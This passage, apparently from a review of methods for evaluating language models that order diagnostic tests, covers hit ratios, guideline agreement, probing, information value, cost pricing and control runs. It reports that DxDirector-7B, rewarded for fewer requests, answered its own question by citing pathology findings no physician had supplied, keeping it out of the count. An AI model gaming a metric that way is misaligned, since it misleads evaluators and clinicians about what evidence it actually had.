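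On 750 MIMIC-IV cases, which contain 3,735 points at which the model must name a test, Qiu and colleagues' DiagAgent reached a hit ratio of 68.49%, while general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 30%. On cases from published reports, outpatient notes and a synthetic collection, GPT-4o's hit ratio was 52.09% and DiagAgent's was 65.30%. GPT-4o scored higher on these cases because the reference had changed from one American hospital's orders for very ill patients to lists of key tests extracted from other texts. It is therefore doubtful that the general-purpose models order the wrong tests more than two thirds of the time, as their MIMIC-IV scores imply. DiagAgent's training on simulated MIMIC-IV patients included a reward for relevant tests, so much of its lead on the MIMIC-IV cases probably came from learning that hospital's ordering patterns. Its remaining lead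 of 13 points on the other cases suggests some general skill as well.

In complete workups on the MIMIC-IV cases, DiagAgent requested 52.14% of the reference tests, more than four times the share of any competitor. Much of this gap comes from when the models stop testing. The reference workups contain about five tests each, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.5 turns. If it used its last turn for the diagnosis and each earlier turn for one test, it requested about 1.5 tests per patient, so its recall could not have exceeded about 30% even if every test it requested was in the reference workup.

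High agreement with the reference isn't necessary for a correct diagnosis either. On the cases from other sources, DiagAgent had the highest F1, at only 33.63%, yet it diagnosed 63.84% of cases correctly, compared with 60.12% for Claude Sonnet 4. Different tests can lead to the same diagnosis, although DiagGym may have made this easier because it is given the diagnosis when it generates test results.

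Qiu and colleagues wanted a better measure of a workup than resemblance, so they had senior physicians write criteria for 399 cases, about eight per case. A criterion can require a particular test, require one test before another, or require the model to rule out a dangerous disease, and each is weighted by importance. GPT-4o then checks which criteria a workup meets. DiagAgent earned 32.86% of the weighted points on the MIMIC-IV cases and 50.27% on the others, where Claude Sonnet 4 earned 39.07%. For the invented woman, a physician might give the most weight to looking for the source of the bleeding and none to the ECG. Model C would then lose many points, and model A would lose none for skipping the ECG. Because physicians have to write the criteria by hand, the method suits hundreds of cases better than thousands.

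#### Agreement with imaging guidelines

A guideline is a standard that doesn't depend on what one patient's doctors did. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases*, use the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, which list the suitable scans for 224 kinds of clinical problem. The researchers took 100 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, cut the notes down to the history and vital signs, and obtained 117 patient scenarios. Two radiologists and two senior medical students agreed on the best imaging for each. The main score is the share of ordered scans that are appropriate:

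imaging accuracy = (ordered scans that are appropriate) / (all ordered scans)

Two error rates accompany it, one for unnecessary orders, where the patient got imaging without needing any, and one for missed orders, where the patient needed imaging but got none.

| | Imaging accuracy | Unnecessary imaging | Missed imaging | Scans per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 39.3% | 7.76% | 6.03% | 1.41 |
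| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.0% | 6.90% | 3.45% | 1.83 |
| Llama 3 | 61.5% | 6.90% | 6.03% | 1.54 |

The models chose the guideline topic that fitted the patient, and a program looked up the scans listed under it. In the researchers' tests on five collections of short case summaries, this lookup raised Claude's accuracy by at least 42% compared with letting it name a scan itself. The clinicians treated the patients without this lookup, and fewer than 1% of doctors in an earlier survey turned first to these guidelines. The table is therefore a fair measure of how closely the models' and clinicians' orders follow the guidelines, but it doesn't reliably show who chose better for the patient, since a clinician may have had good local reasons to order something else.

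Yao and colleagues measure overlap with the Dice coefficient, which for two lists of tests is the same formula as F1. The two models' orders overlapped with each other by 65.5%, but each overlapped with the clinicians' by only about 10%. An evaluator who used the clinicians' orders as the reference would conclude that the models chose almost everything badly, while one who used the guidelines would conclude that they chose better than the clinicians. This disagreement is the strongest reason not to treat a low match with a hospital record as waste.

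Guidelines also have gaps. The researchers had to drop 719 of their 2,513 case summaries because the criteria gave no advice on the complaint. The criteria also depend on details that a short summary may omit. For a possible clot in the lung, the criteria advise against imaging if the doctor has little suspicion of a clot and a D-dimer test (a blood test for clot breakdown) is negative, but recommend a CT angiogram or another kind of lung scan if suspicion is high. Yao and colleagues kept one version of each topic, usually the most typical emergency, and for lung clots they kept the high-suspicion version. Model B's CT angiogram would therefore count as appropriate if someone filed the invented woman under "suspected pulmonary embolism", but as unnecessary under the low-suspicion version.

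The larger limitation for a full-process evaluation is that these criteria cover only scans. They could score model B's X-ray and angiogram but not its blood count, ferritin or thyroid test. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the method to other guidelines, such as those on when to perform endoscopy, which would let it score the colonoscopy too.

#### Probing the diagnosis after each finding

Probing measures how each test result changes the model's diagnosis, whereas all the earlier measures compare the request with a list. After each result, the evaluators ask the model for its current diagnosis, judge it, and compare it with the previous one. They do this in a separate copy of the conversation, because naming a disease may make the model stick to it when choosing its next test.

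In the invented case, a model's leading diagnosis might be an underactive thyroid at the start, change to iron deficiency after the blood count, stay the same after the ferritin and the chest X-ray, and change to bowel cancer after the colonoscopy. If a test gets credit only for making the diagnosis correct, the colonoscopy gets all of it, even though a model would have had little reason to order one without the blood count. Asking the model for probabilities as well gives a finer measure. Its estimate for bowel cancer might rise from 1% to 8% after the blood count and to 10% after the ferritin, then stay at 10% after the X-ray.

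*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) applies probing to GPT-5.5. The model asks for one piece of evidence at a time, and a matching program releases at most one fact from the case. A fresh copy of the model then gives a diagnosis using only the facts released so far. For comparison, the model reads the completed case without the reference diagnosis, picks the most useful facts and puts them in order, and a fresh copy gives a diagnosis from those facts. The main results cover 181 cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record.

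| Steps | Correct, with facts the model requested | Correct, with facts it chose in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The gap shows that GPT-5.5 often failed to request facts that it selected as useful once it had seen them. The number of facts explains only part of the gap. Three requests produced about two new facts on average, and when Ling cut the hindsight selection to the same number, it still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. Awkward wording doesn't explain the gap, because on 120 cases accuracy after three steps was 31.7% whether the model wrote its own requests or picked from a menu of available tests with the results hidden.

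However, ranking tests in hindsight is an unfairly high standard. A model that has seen a colonoscopy report showing a tumour will rank the colonoscopy first. Before the result, that test might have been one of several reasonable choices, and no doctor could have known which would be most useful. The 40-point gap after three steps is therefore an upper limit on what better requests could add, and Ling treats the hindsight ranking as a reference point rather than an achievable policy.

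Ling's log of requests also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Over six requests, 58.7% brought a new fact, 25.3% asked for something the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. The rule that Xu and colleagues use would probably count about 84% of these requests as useful, because a repeated request still appears in the case report. After six requests, the model had found just 26.9% of the facts that it would have put among its first six in hindsight. Evaluators who use the useful share should at least remove repeats before they calculate it.

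The log can also show how a model responds to a failed request. After asking for something it already had, GPT-5.5 got a new fact from its next request 49.7% of the time if it switched to another kind of evidence, and 17.1% if it stayed with the same kind. After a request that matched nothing, it got a new fact 27.6% of the time if it switched and 65.4% if it stayed. Ling didn't assign these choices at random, so the figures don't prove that switching or staying caused the differences.

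Probing multiplies the amount of judging, because every request needs an extra diagnosis and an extra verdict. It also scores the choice of test together with the ability to interpret the result. If a model receives the colonoscopy report and still answers "iron-deficiency anaemia", probing will mark an excellent request as useless.

#### The expected value of a test

A result can turn out to be helpful by luck, and a well-chosen test can come back normal. The expected value of information, which decision-theory systems use to choose the next test, judges a request by what the doctor could have known when ordering it:

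value of a test = expected harm without it − expected harm with it − the test's own burden

The figures in this example are made up. Model B's CT angiogram finds 90% of lung clots and gives a false alarm in 5% of people without one. Leaving a clot untreated counts as 100 points of harm, and giving blood thinners to a woman who has no clot and is bleeding from her bowel counts as 30.

Suppose 1% of women like her have a clot, or 10 in 1,000. The scan finds 9 of them and gives about 50 false positives, so only about 15% of women with a positive scan have a clot. Treating all 59 women with positive scans would lose 50 × 30 = 1,500 points, while leaving them untreated would lose 9 × 100 = 900, so the doctor should withhold the drugs whatever the scan shows. A test that can't change the decision has no value, and this one also costs money and exposes her to radiation.

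Now suppose that she suddenly became breathless and has a swollen leg, so the probability of a clot is 20%. Of 1,000 such women, 200 have a clot. Without a scan, the better policy is to treat nobody, which causes 200 × 100 = 20,000 points of harm, compared with 800 × 30 = 24,000 for treating everybody. With a scan, the doctor treats the 180 women whose clots it finds and the 40 who get false alarms. The harm falls to 20 × 100 + 40 × 30 = 3,200 points, which is 16.8 points less per woman. The doctor should order the scan unless the scan itself does more harm than that.

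The request is identical in both situations, so checking it against the case file can't distinguish them. The same method supports ordering the colonoscopy. With the earlier figures, giving 1,000 women iron tablets alone would leave 100 cancers undetected, while colonoscopy would leave 5. At 100 points per missed cancer, colonoscopy lowers the average penalty by 9.5 points per woman, before counting the burden of the test itself.

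Some researchers skip the harm figures and measure only how much a test should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information from a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. This is about 0.42 bits for the colonoscopy and about 0.03 bits for the CT angiogram at 1%. The ranking is sensible, but the angiogram still gets a small positive score even though its result would change nothing. Entropy also doesn't depend on how serious each disease is, so a test that resolves uncertainty about a harmless condition can score higher than one that rules out a rare emergency.

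To get the probabilities that either calculation needs, evaluators could ask physicians to estimate them for the few most important decisions in each case, which is practical for a small benchmark. They could also use the tested model's own probabilities, but this would measure only whether its requests are consistent with its beliefs. A model that wrongly believes a clot is likely would still get credit for ordering the scan. Evaluators could also use a simulator like DiagGym to draw many possible results for a test under each candidate diagnosis and count how often the result would change the treatment. They would still have to supply the probability of each diagnosis, and any error in the simulator would affect the calculated value of the test.

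## Counting requests and pricing the workup

Even a well-chosen test takes staff time, costs money and inconveniences the patient. Evaluators therefore also measure the total burden of a workup, and the simplest way is to count the requests.

### The number of requests per case

For this measure, evaluators count everything the model asked the physician to do in each case, then average over all the cases. Xu and colleagues call it the "number of clinical operations" and treat a lower number as better. Their results were similar on the rare diseases, the conference cases and the hospital cases:

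| Models | Mean requests per case |
|---|---|
| DxDirector-7B | About 3 |
| General-purpose commercial models | 4 to 8 |
| Open medical models | Often nearly 10 |

Among the commercial models, o1-preview and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, made fewer requests than GPT-4o.

A model can also get a low request count by answering too early. In the headache case, o3-mini made no requests and wrongly answered "brain abscess". Answering too early can't be the main reason for DxDirector-7B's low count, because it was also the most accurate model on all three sets.

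As with the useful share, the count depends on what the evaluators treat as one request. The transcripts of the headache case give two quite different pictures:

| Model | Messages to the physician | Numbered or single questions in them | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DxDirector-7B | 2 | 2 | Neurocysticercosis (correct) |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 8 | Brain tumour |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 5 | Colloid cyst |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0 | Brain abscess |

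DeepSeek-V3 made half as many requests as DxDirector-7B if each message counts as one request, but more than twice as many if each question does. The published definition doesn't make clear which count applies.

DxDirector-7B can also keep a question out of the count by answering it itself. In the same case, it generated a question about whether the patient had risk factors for a tapeworm infection and labelled it as one to answer itself. Its answer cited the pathology findings that no physician had reported. Evaluators can catch this by reading the questions a model assigns to itself and counting any that only the patient or a test could answer.

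A single request can also require a lot of work. To answer DxDirector-7B's question about tissue findings in the woman with a bump on her lip, a real clinic would have had to cut out a sample, stain it and examine it under a microscope. That counts as one request, the same as asking how long the bump has been there.

For these reasons, request counts from different benchmarks aren't comparable. DxDirector-7B made about 3 requests per conference case, while the physicians who took SDBench made about 14 on cases from the same series. Much of that gap could come from differences in the benchmarks' rules, since SDBench's Gatekeeper refuses the kind of broad question that DxDirector-7B often asked.

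### A model trained to ask for less

DxDirector-7B's training reward also depended on the number of requests. A right diagnosis earned 10 divided by that number, so it earned 5 after 2 requests and 2 after 5 requests. A wrong diagnosis earned 0.

Xu and colleagues used these rewards to compare possible next steps. At each point in a case, the model wrote three candidate steps, and the researchers scored each one by the diagnosis it eventually led to. If the first led to the right diagnosis after 2 requests, the second to the right diagnosis after 5, and the third to a wrong diagnosis after 1, their rewards would be 5, 2 and 0. The researchers paired each candidate with every candidate that earned less, then trained the model to be more likely to write the better step in each pair.

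Only the order of the rewards matters in this method, so a reward of 5 against 2 has the same effect as 5 against 4.9. Accuracy comes first in any one comparison: a right diagnosis after 20 requests, which earns 0.5, still ranks above a wrong one after a single request.

Over many comparisons, though, the method can favour stopping too soon. Suppose that, for 100 similar patients, stopping after 2 requests gives the right diagnosis for 60, and continuing to 5 requests gives it for all 100. The short workup is preferred in 60 comparisons because it is right with fewer requests, and the long one is preferred in the other 40. The training would therefore push the model towards the short workup, even though it misses 40 diagnoses that the long one gets right. Testing the model before and after this stage would show whether it became less accurate as it made fewer requests.

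DxDirector-7B's low count therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the model is better than its competitors at deciding when to stop making requests. Nobody had trained the other models to make fewer requests, and the prompt that kept them from diagnosing immediately probably raised their counts. A fairer test would set the same request limit for every model, perhaps 3, then 6, then 10, and compare accuracy at each limit.

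### From a test order to a price

A request count gives a ferritin test the same weight as a colonoscopy. SDBench uses prices instead. King and Nori explain that without cost limits, a system might order every possible test, regardless of expense, discomfort or delay.

Nori and colleagues price a workup in these steps:

1. The model orders a test in ordinary words, such as "CT chest with contrast".
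2. A lookup system built on a language model translates the order into one or more Current Procedural Terminology codes, the standard codes that American doctors use for billing.
3. The system looks up each code in a 2023 price table from one large US health system, which published it under a federal rule on price transparency.
4. If an order matches no code, a language model estimates the price. This happened for fewer than 2% of tests.
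5. Questions and physical examinations cost a flat $300 per visit. A visit covers any number of questions in a row and ends when the model orders a test.
6. The evaluators add up the tests and visits for each case, then average the totals over all the cases.

The match rate of over 98% measures how often the system found a code, whether or not it was the right one. "Colonoscopy", for example, has separate codes with and without a biopsy. Someone who knows medical billing could check a sample of orders, starting with the expensive ones, where a wrong code changes the total most.

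Here are the three models that requested tests for the invented woman, with made-up prices. Each workup starts with questions for her, which take one visit.

| Item | Price | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Blood count | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Ferritin | $40 | $40 | $40 | – |
| Colonoscopy with biopsy | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | – |
| Chest X-ray | $150 | – | $150 | – |
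| Thyroid test | $50 | – | $50 | – |
| CT angiogram of the lungs | $1,200 | – | $1,200 | – |
| **Total** | | **$2,870** | **$4,270** | **$330** |

Models A and B both find the cancer, but B's workup costs $1,400 more. The angiogram accounts for $1,200 of the difference, so price distinguishes that doubtful request from B's sensible thyroid test, which the share of useful requests could not. Model C's workup is by far the cheapest, but C misses the cancer.

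Model B ordered every test that model A did and more, so its workup costs at least as much under any price list. When each model orders a test that the other doesn't, the price list can determine which workup costs less. For example, two scans at $1,200 each cost less than a colonoscopy priced between $2,400 and $3,000, but they would cost more at a hospital that charged $1,500 per scan.

The visit rule also affects which requests look economical. If model A asked the woman about her bowel habits after seeing the ferritin result, that would start a second visit and add $300, more than the $270 cost of the blood count, ferritin, thyroid test and chest X-ray combined. A model that keeps its costs down under this rule will ask all its questions at the start, whereas a real doctor can often ask one more by telephone.

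A question can also reveal the results of tests that would be expensive to order. Nori and colleagues print a complete transcript for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. One question from Microsoft's MAI-DxO was whether she had had any recent scans and what they had found. The Gatekeeper's reply gave the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. Under the pricing rules, that question was part of a $300 visit, while a model that ordered the same three scans would have been charged for them.

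A real doctor would read a patient's earlier scans without paying for them again. But these scans were part of the workup in the published case, and the Gatekeeper is supposed to withhold imaging until a model orders it. To treat all models alike, evaluators can either charge for every result the Gatekeeper releases or include the earlier scans in the opening case description for every model.

### Accuracy and cost together

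MAI-DxO, with its panel of five simulated doctors, is a set of instructions that can run on top of different language models. The doctors' jobs include ranking the likeliest diagnoses, choosing tests, looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis and objecting to expensive tests that would reveal little. Three versions matter for the cost results:

- In the budgeted version, a separate program estimates what the workup has cost so far and what each proposed test would add, and the panel can then cancel tests.
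- In the unconstrained version, the panel has no budget and sees no running total.
- In the combined version, several panels work on the case independently, and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses. Its cost includes the tests that all the panels ordered, with duplicates taken into account.

The 2025 preprint gives these results on the 304 cases, with all three versions running on OpenAI's o3:

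| System | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, combined runs | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The accuracy-cost frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. In this table it consists of the three versions of MAI-DxO. GPT-4o is off the frontier because budgeted MAI-DxO costs less and is more accurate, and o3 on its own is off because all three versions beat it on both measures. Which version is best depends on how much someone would pay for more correct diagnoses, which the frontier doesn't show.

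Without MAI-DxO, the more accurate models generally spent more. Models that ordered few tests got 30% to 50% of cases right, and those that reached 70% to 79% spent about $4,000 to $7,900. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' low spending a false economy because these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have found the right one.

MAI-DxO's largest effect on o3 was to lower its costs. The budgeted version was about as accurate as o3 alone and cost 69% less. One case shows how the system could save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a blood test,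 and gave the correct diagnosis for $795.

The researchers chose that example to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often such savings occur. The instructions for o3 alone may also have widened the average gap. They were to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money. Some of o3's $7,850 may therefore come from following those instructions. Running o3 again with one added sentence about keeping costs down would show how much of the saving requires a panel of five simulated doctors.

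The cost also depends on how many tests a model may order at once. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on the 56 hidden cases, allowing it up to three tests or five questions per turn, and then ran it again with one request at a time. Accuracy was 83.9% both times, but the average cost fell from $5,084 with grouped requests to $3,991 with single ones, probably because the model could see each result before ordering the next test. The researchers still used grouped requests for their main results because clinicians considered them more realistic.

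### The *Science* version and ordinary patients

The results in the October 2026 version, published in *Science*, show the same general pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 conference cases correctly, and a version tuned for low cost reached 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. MAI-DxO also scored 80% on the new set of more typical emergency cases. 박 reports Microsoft's claim that the system's estimated costs were a half or a third of those of existing systems.

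Ratios like these depend on the comparison system. With the 2025 figures, a third of the cost of o3 alone would be about $2,600, and half the cost of GPT-4o would be about $1,400. The ratios are therefore hard to interpret without the dollar amounts and the name of the comparison system. 박 adds that Microsoft will share its cost-estimation algorithm with researchers, who could then price their own models' workups in the same way. As EconoTimes points out, the savings were calculated from a simulation, and no hospital has yet spent less because of them.

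There is also evidence that language models recommend overly expensive care for ordinary patients. In Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), 24 AI systems wrote plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. The researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 rates for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The AI plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating doctors' plans.

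Most of the difference came from the two thirds of visits in which the doctor ordered no tests and every AI system recommended some. Systems built for medicine recommended no fewer tests than general chatbots. Telling the systems to be careful about cost narrowed the gap but did not close it, which suggests that a similar instruction would reduce o3's spending on SDBench without bringing it down to a doctor's level.

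The study was not a full-process evaluation, because each system wrote its plan in one go and could not order a blood count, see a normal result and stop. A higher price doesn't prove worse care, since some of the extra tests may have been worth doing. Even so, the study points to a kind of waste that can't be measured with SDBench's conference cases, because all of those patients needed tests.

### What a price leaves out

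Nori and colleagues use price as a stand-in for the other burdens of testing, and it often works, because invasive procedures and scans tend to cost more than blood tests. They also list what it misses:

- **Risk and pain.** A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle, is usually cheaper than an MRI scan. It is also more unpleasant and can cause complications, while an MRI uses no needle and no X-rays.
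- **Delay.** Ordering one test at a time saved MAI-DxO about $1,100 per case. For a patient with a suspected infection of the brain, waiting for each result before ordering the next test could be dangerous.
- **Local availability.** A small clinic may have no scanner, so a $1,200 scan there also involves a journey and perhaps a wait of weeks.
- **Insurance.** An insurer may have to approve a test first or may refuse to pay for it.

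Prices vary by region, hospital and insurer. They also leave out the doctor's time in writing reports, the upkeep of machines and the patient's travel. Nori and colleagues describe their estimates as first-order approximations that are useful for comparisons because every system faces the same price list. That is reasonable for a gap as wide as the one between $7,850 and $2,397. For narrow gaps, evaluators can price the workups again from a second list and check whether the models' ranking changes.

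Evaluators already have each model's list of orders, so they can easily report some of the missing burdens in separate columns by counting the invasive procedures, the scans that use radiation and the rounds of testing. For the invented woman, models A and B each ordered one invasive procedure, but only B ordered scans that use radiation, the X-ray and the angiogram. A single total would hide this difference, which matters because a doctor may accept a higher price to spare a patient a risky test.

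### Why cost per correct diagnosis misleads

It is tempting to combine the two measures by dividing the average cost by the accuracy, which gives the cost per correct diagnosis. With the 2025 figures, the results are:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $3,000 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $5,568 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 81.9% | $5,781 |
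| MAI-DxO, combined runs | 85.5% | $8,402 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $9,987 |

On this measure, GPT-4o looks slightly better than unconstrained MAI-DxO, although it misdiagnoses 51 patients in every 100 and MAI-DxO misdiagnoses 18. Even less accurate systems can score better. A model that asks a few questions in one $300 visit, orders no tests and guesses right 15% of the time would have a cost per correct diagnosis of 300 / 0.15 = $2,000. That is the lowest of all, but the model would misdiagnose 85 patients in 100.

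The ratio is misleading because it leaves out the cost of a missed diagnosis. A patient with the wrong diagnosis comes back sicker, has more tests and may receive harmful treatment. Model C spent only $330 on the woman in the invented case, but it missed her cancer, which would keep growing until someone looked for it.

Incomplete workups also cost less because tests are missing from them. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compares models in English and Polish, therefore prices a workup only if the model suggested a plausible diagnosis and got full marks for its choice of further tests. This removes the reward for leaving tests out. However, each model's average then covers different patients, and a model that solves only the easy cases will have a low average cost because easy cases need few tests. Comparing two models' costs on the cases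 that both got right avoids this problem.

A better way to weigh accuracy against cost is to ask what each additional correct diagnosis costs when one system replaces another:

cost per additional correct diagnosis = (difference in average cost) / (difference in accuracy)

Replacing GPT-4o with unconstrained MAI-DxO costs (4,735 − 2,745) / (0.819 − 0.493), or about $6,100 for each additional patient diagnosed correctly. Most people would probably consider that a bargain for patients this seriously ill, although the simple ratio ranked GPT-4o higher. Replacing budgeted MAI-DxO with the combined version costs (7,184 − 2,397) / (0.855 − 0.799), or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the right diagnosis would change the patient's treatment. The estimate is also rough, because the combined version's lead is only 17 of the 304 cases.

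## Separating poor test choice from poor reasoning

A wrong diagnosis can come from poor test choice or from poor interpretation, and the accuracy score doesn't show which. The difference matters because a model that interprets findings well but chooses tests badly could still help a doctor who orders the tests.

Suppose that Model D and Model E each take 100 cases, and that each case has one decisive finding, like the invented woman's biopsy.

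| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model obtained the decisive finding | 50 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses in those cases | 43 | 48 |
| Correct diagnoses in the other cases | 7 | 2 |
| All correct diagnoses | 50 | 50 |

Models D and E both score 50%. Model D is right in 86% of the cases where it has the decisive finding, but it obtains that finding only half the time. Model E obtains it in 80 cases and then misreads it in two in five of them.

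Evaluators can fill in such a table from the transcripts if a doctor marks the decisive finding in each file. But the 50 cases in which Model D found the decisive result may be the easy ones, so its 86% might not carry over to the rest. To check this, evaluators use control runs, which repeat the same cases with part of the task removed.

### Five runs of the same cases

| Run | What the model receives | For the invented woman |
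|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | The opening, after which it must diagnose | She is tired and breathless |
| Questions only | Answers to its questions, but no tests | Also her periods, diet and bowel habits, if it asks |
| Full process | Whatever it requests | Depends on the model |
| Expert-chosen tests | The history and the results that a physician selected | Blood count, ferritin and colonoscopy |
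| Full information | The whole patient file | Her history and all five test results |

The difference between two runs measures one part of the work:

- From complaint only to questions only, the gain comes from the model's questions.
- From questions only to the full process, it comes from the tests the model chose.
- From the full process to expert-chosen tests, the gain is what the model lost by choosing its own tests and deciding when to stop.
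- From expert-chosen tests to full information, a gain means that the other results were useful, and a loss means that they distracted the model.
- Errors that remain with full information come from missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, a faulty file or the judge.

The run with expert-chosen tests is also the fairest way to compare how two models interpret findings, because both see exactly the same results.

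Test choice can't be fully separated from reasoning, because choosing a test takes reasoning. A model that treats iron deficiency as a sufficient explanation won't order a colonoscopy, but it will diagnose bowel cancer if given the colonoscopy report. The control runs would count this failure as poor test choice, although the model's mistake was not looking for the cause of the woman's iron deficiency.

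Nori and colleagues ran five versions of MAI-DxO and plotted their accuracy against cost. The two most cost-conscious versions are Instant Answer, which receives only the patient's complaint, and Question Only, which costs a flat $300 per case. None of the five receives the whole case at once, so the chart shows how much accuracy the tests added, but not how much more a better choice of tests could have added.

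Question Only also lets a model obtain test results without ordering tests, as MAI-DxO's question about earlier scans showed. Evaluators who want a questions-only run need to remove test results from the file first.

Invented results cause a different mismatch. In the transcript that Nori and colleagues print, MAI-DxO ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens and scars tissue, first on its list of diagnoses and ordered a blood test for the antibody involved. The published case didn't contain the result, so the Gatekeeper invented a normal one, and the disease fell to third. A full-information run built from the published case would lack that result. Evaluators can fix this by adding the invented results to the file before the run.

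### How much of the possible gain a model captures

Suppose a model diagnoses 20% of cases from the complaint only, 50% in the full process and 80% with full information. Its requests gained 30 points out of a possible 60:

share of possible gain = (full process − complaint only) / (full information − complaint only) = (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 50%

If the model solves in each run every case it solved in the run before, then out of 100 cases it solves 20 from the opening alone and 30 more with the findings it requests. It could have solved another 30 with the right findings, and it fails the last 20 whatever it sees. Better test choice could help with the second group of 30 but not with the last 20.

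The ratio is misleading when the file contains the diagnosis. The woman's file includes the phrase "adenocarcinoma of the ascending colon", so with full information the model only has to copy a pathologist's conclusion. Suppose that removing the pathology reports lowers the full-information score from 80% to 55%. Then the model needed a pathologist's conclusion in about 25 of every 80 cases it solved, and the 80% score is little evidence of whether it can reason from indirect evidence. Evaluators can run the full-information condition with and without such reports and publish both scores. They shouldn't use the 55% in the formula with the original 50%, because the model could still order the biopsy in the full process.

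If the model remembers some of the cases, its starting score is too high, which hides part of what its test requests achieved. Suppose it recognised 10 of the 20 cases it solved from the complaint, and would otherwise have needed tests to solve those 10. Without memory, its scores would have been 10%, 50% and 80%, so its requests would have captured 40 of 70 possible points, or 57%.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the possible gain is small. Scores of 70%, 74% and 78% give 50% again, but on 100 cases the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight patients. Two more correct answers in the full process would raise the ratio to 75%. The ratio should always appear next to the three scores used to calculate it.

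### VivaBench

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2025) introduced VivaBench, which provides the clearest example of a large gap between how models perform when they go through the full process and when they are given full information. A viva voce is an oral exam in which an examiner plays out a case and the student asks for findings. The researchers filtered about 250,000 published case reports to 1,152 candidates, of which 990 passed review by clinicians. They favoured common complaints and excluded exceptionally rare diseases. The scores cover the 934 cases that all six models completed.

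Each case has two phases. The model first questions and examines the patient, then gives a provisional diagnosis. After that it may order laboratory tests and scans, and it ends with a final diagnosis. In a separate run, the model receives all the findings at once. These are the shares of cases in which each model's first answer was an exact match:

| Model | Provisional, before tests | Final, after tests | Full information |
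|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got half as many cases right when it had to ask for the findings as when it was given them. The researchers conclude that the models have the medical knowledge they need but struggle to seek out information and handle uncertainty.

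The models' ranking also changes. Grok 3 Mini beats Qwen 3 by 13 points with full information but trails it by 5 in the full process. An evaluator who picked a model by its full-information score could pick the wrong one for a job that involves ordering tests.

Tests raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about 11 points and Grok 3 Mini's by only 5 or 6. A shortage of tests doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Grok 3 Mini placed 1.6 test orders per case and DeepSeek-R1 placed 1.5. The models could list up to five diagnoses at each stage. Grok 3 Mini kept an average of 2.7 of its provisional diagnoses after seeing the results, while the other models kept between 0.7 and 1.3. This looks like anchoring, which is a fault of reasoning, although Grok 3 Mini may also have ordered less informative tests.

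#### Why the gap is not a pure measure of test choice

Part of the difference between 35% and 69% comes from VivaBench's scoring rules. In the interactive run, a correct diagnosis counted only if the model had also ordered at least one relevant test that supported it, a condition the full-information run did not have. A model that recognised shingles from the description of the rash and ordered nothing would score zero in the interactive run and full marks in the full-information run. Rescoring the interactive run without this condition would show how many points it removed.

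In VivaBench, the model also can't return to the patient after ordering its first test. With the invented woman, the most useful time to ask about bowel habits is after the ferritin result, when the model can no longer ask. If a model asks about a symptom that the case report doesn't mention, the simulated patient denies having it, although the real patient may have had it.

Under a looser standard, which also accepts closely related diagnoses and reasonable alternatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65% before tests, 75% after them and 93% with full information. This shrinks the gap between the scores after tests and with full information from 34 points to 18. But measured from the provisional diagnosis, the tests captured about 35% of the possible gain under both standards, so the model missed most of the gain even when an exact match wasn't required. The rule about supporting tests applies to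 both standards, so it could still exaggerate the shortfall.

Long conversations may add to the loss. The researchers cite earlier work in which models did worse when information arrived over many turns. An evaluator can check for this with a replay, in which a fresh copy of the model receives all the first copy's findings in one message and diagnoses from them. If the fresh copy does better, the first copy had the evidence but did not use it well.

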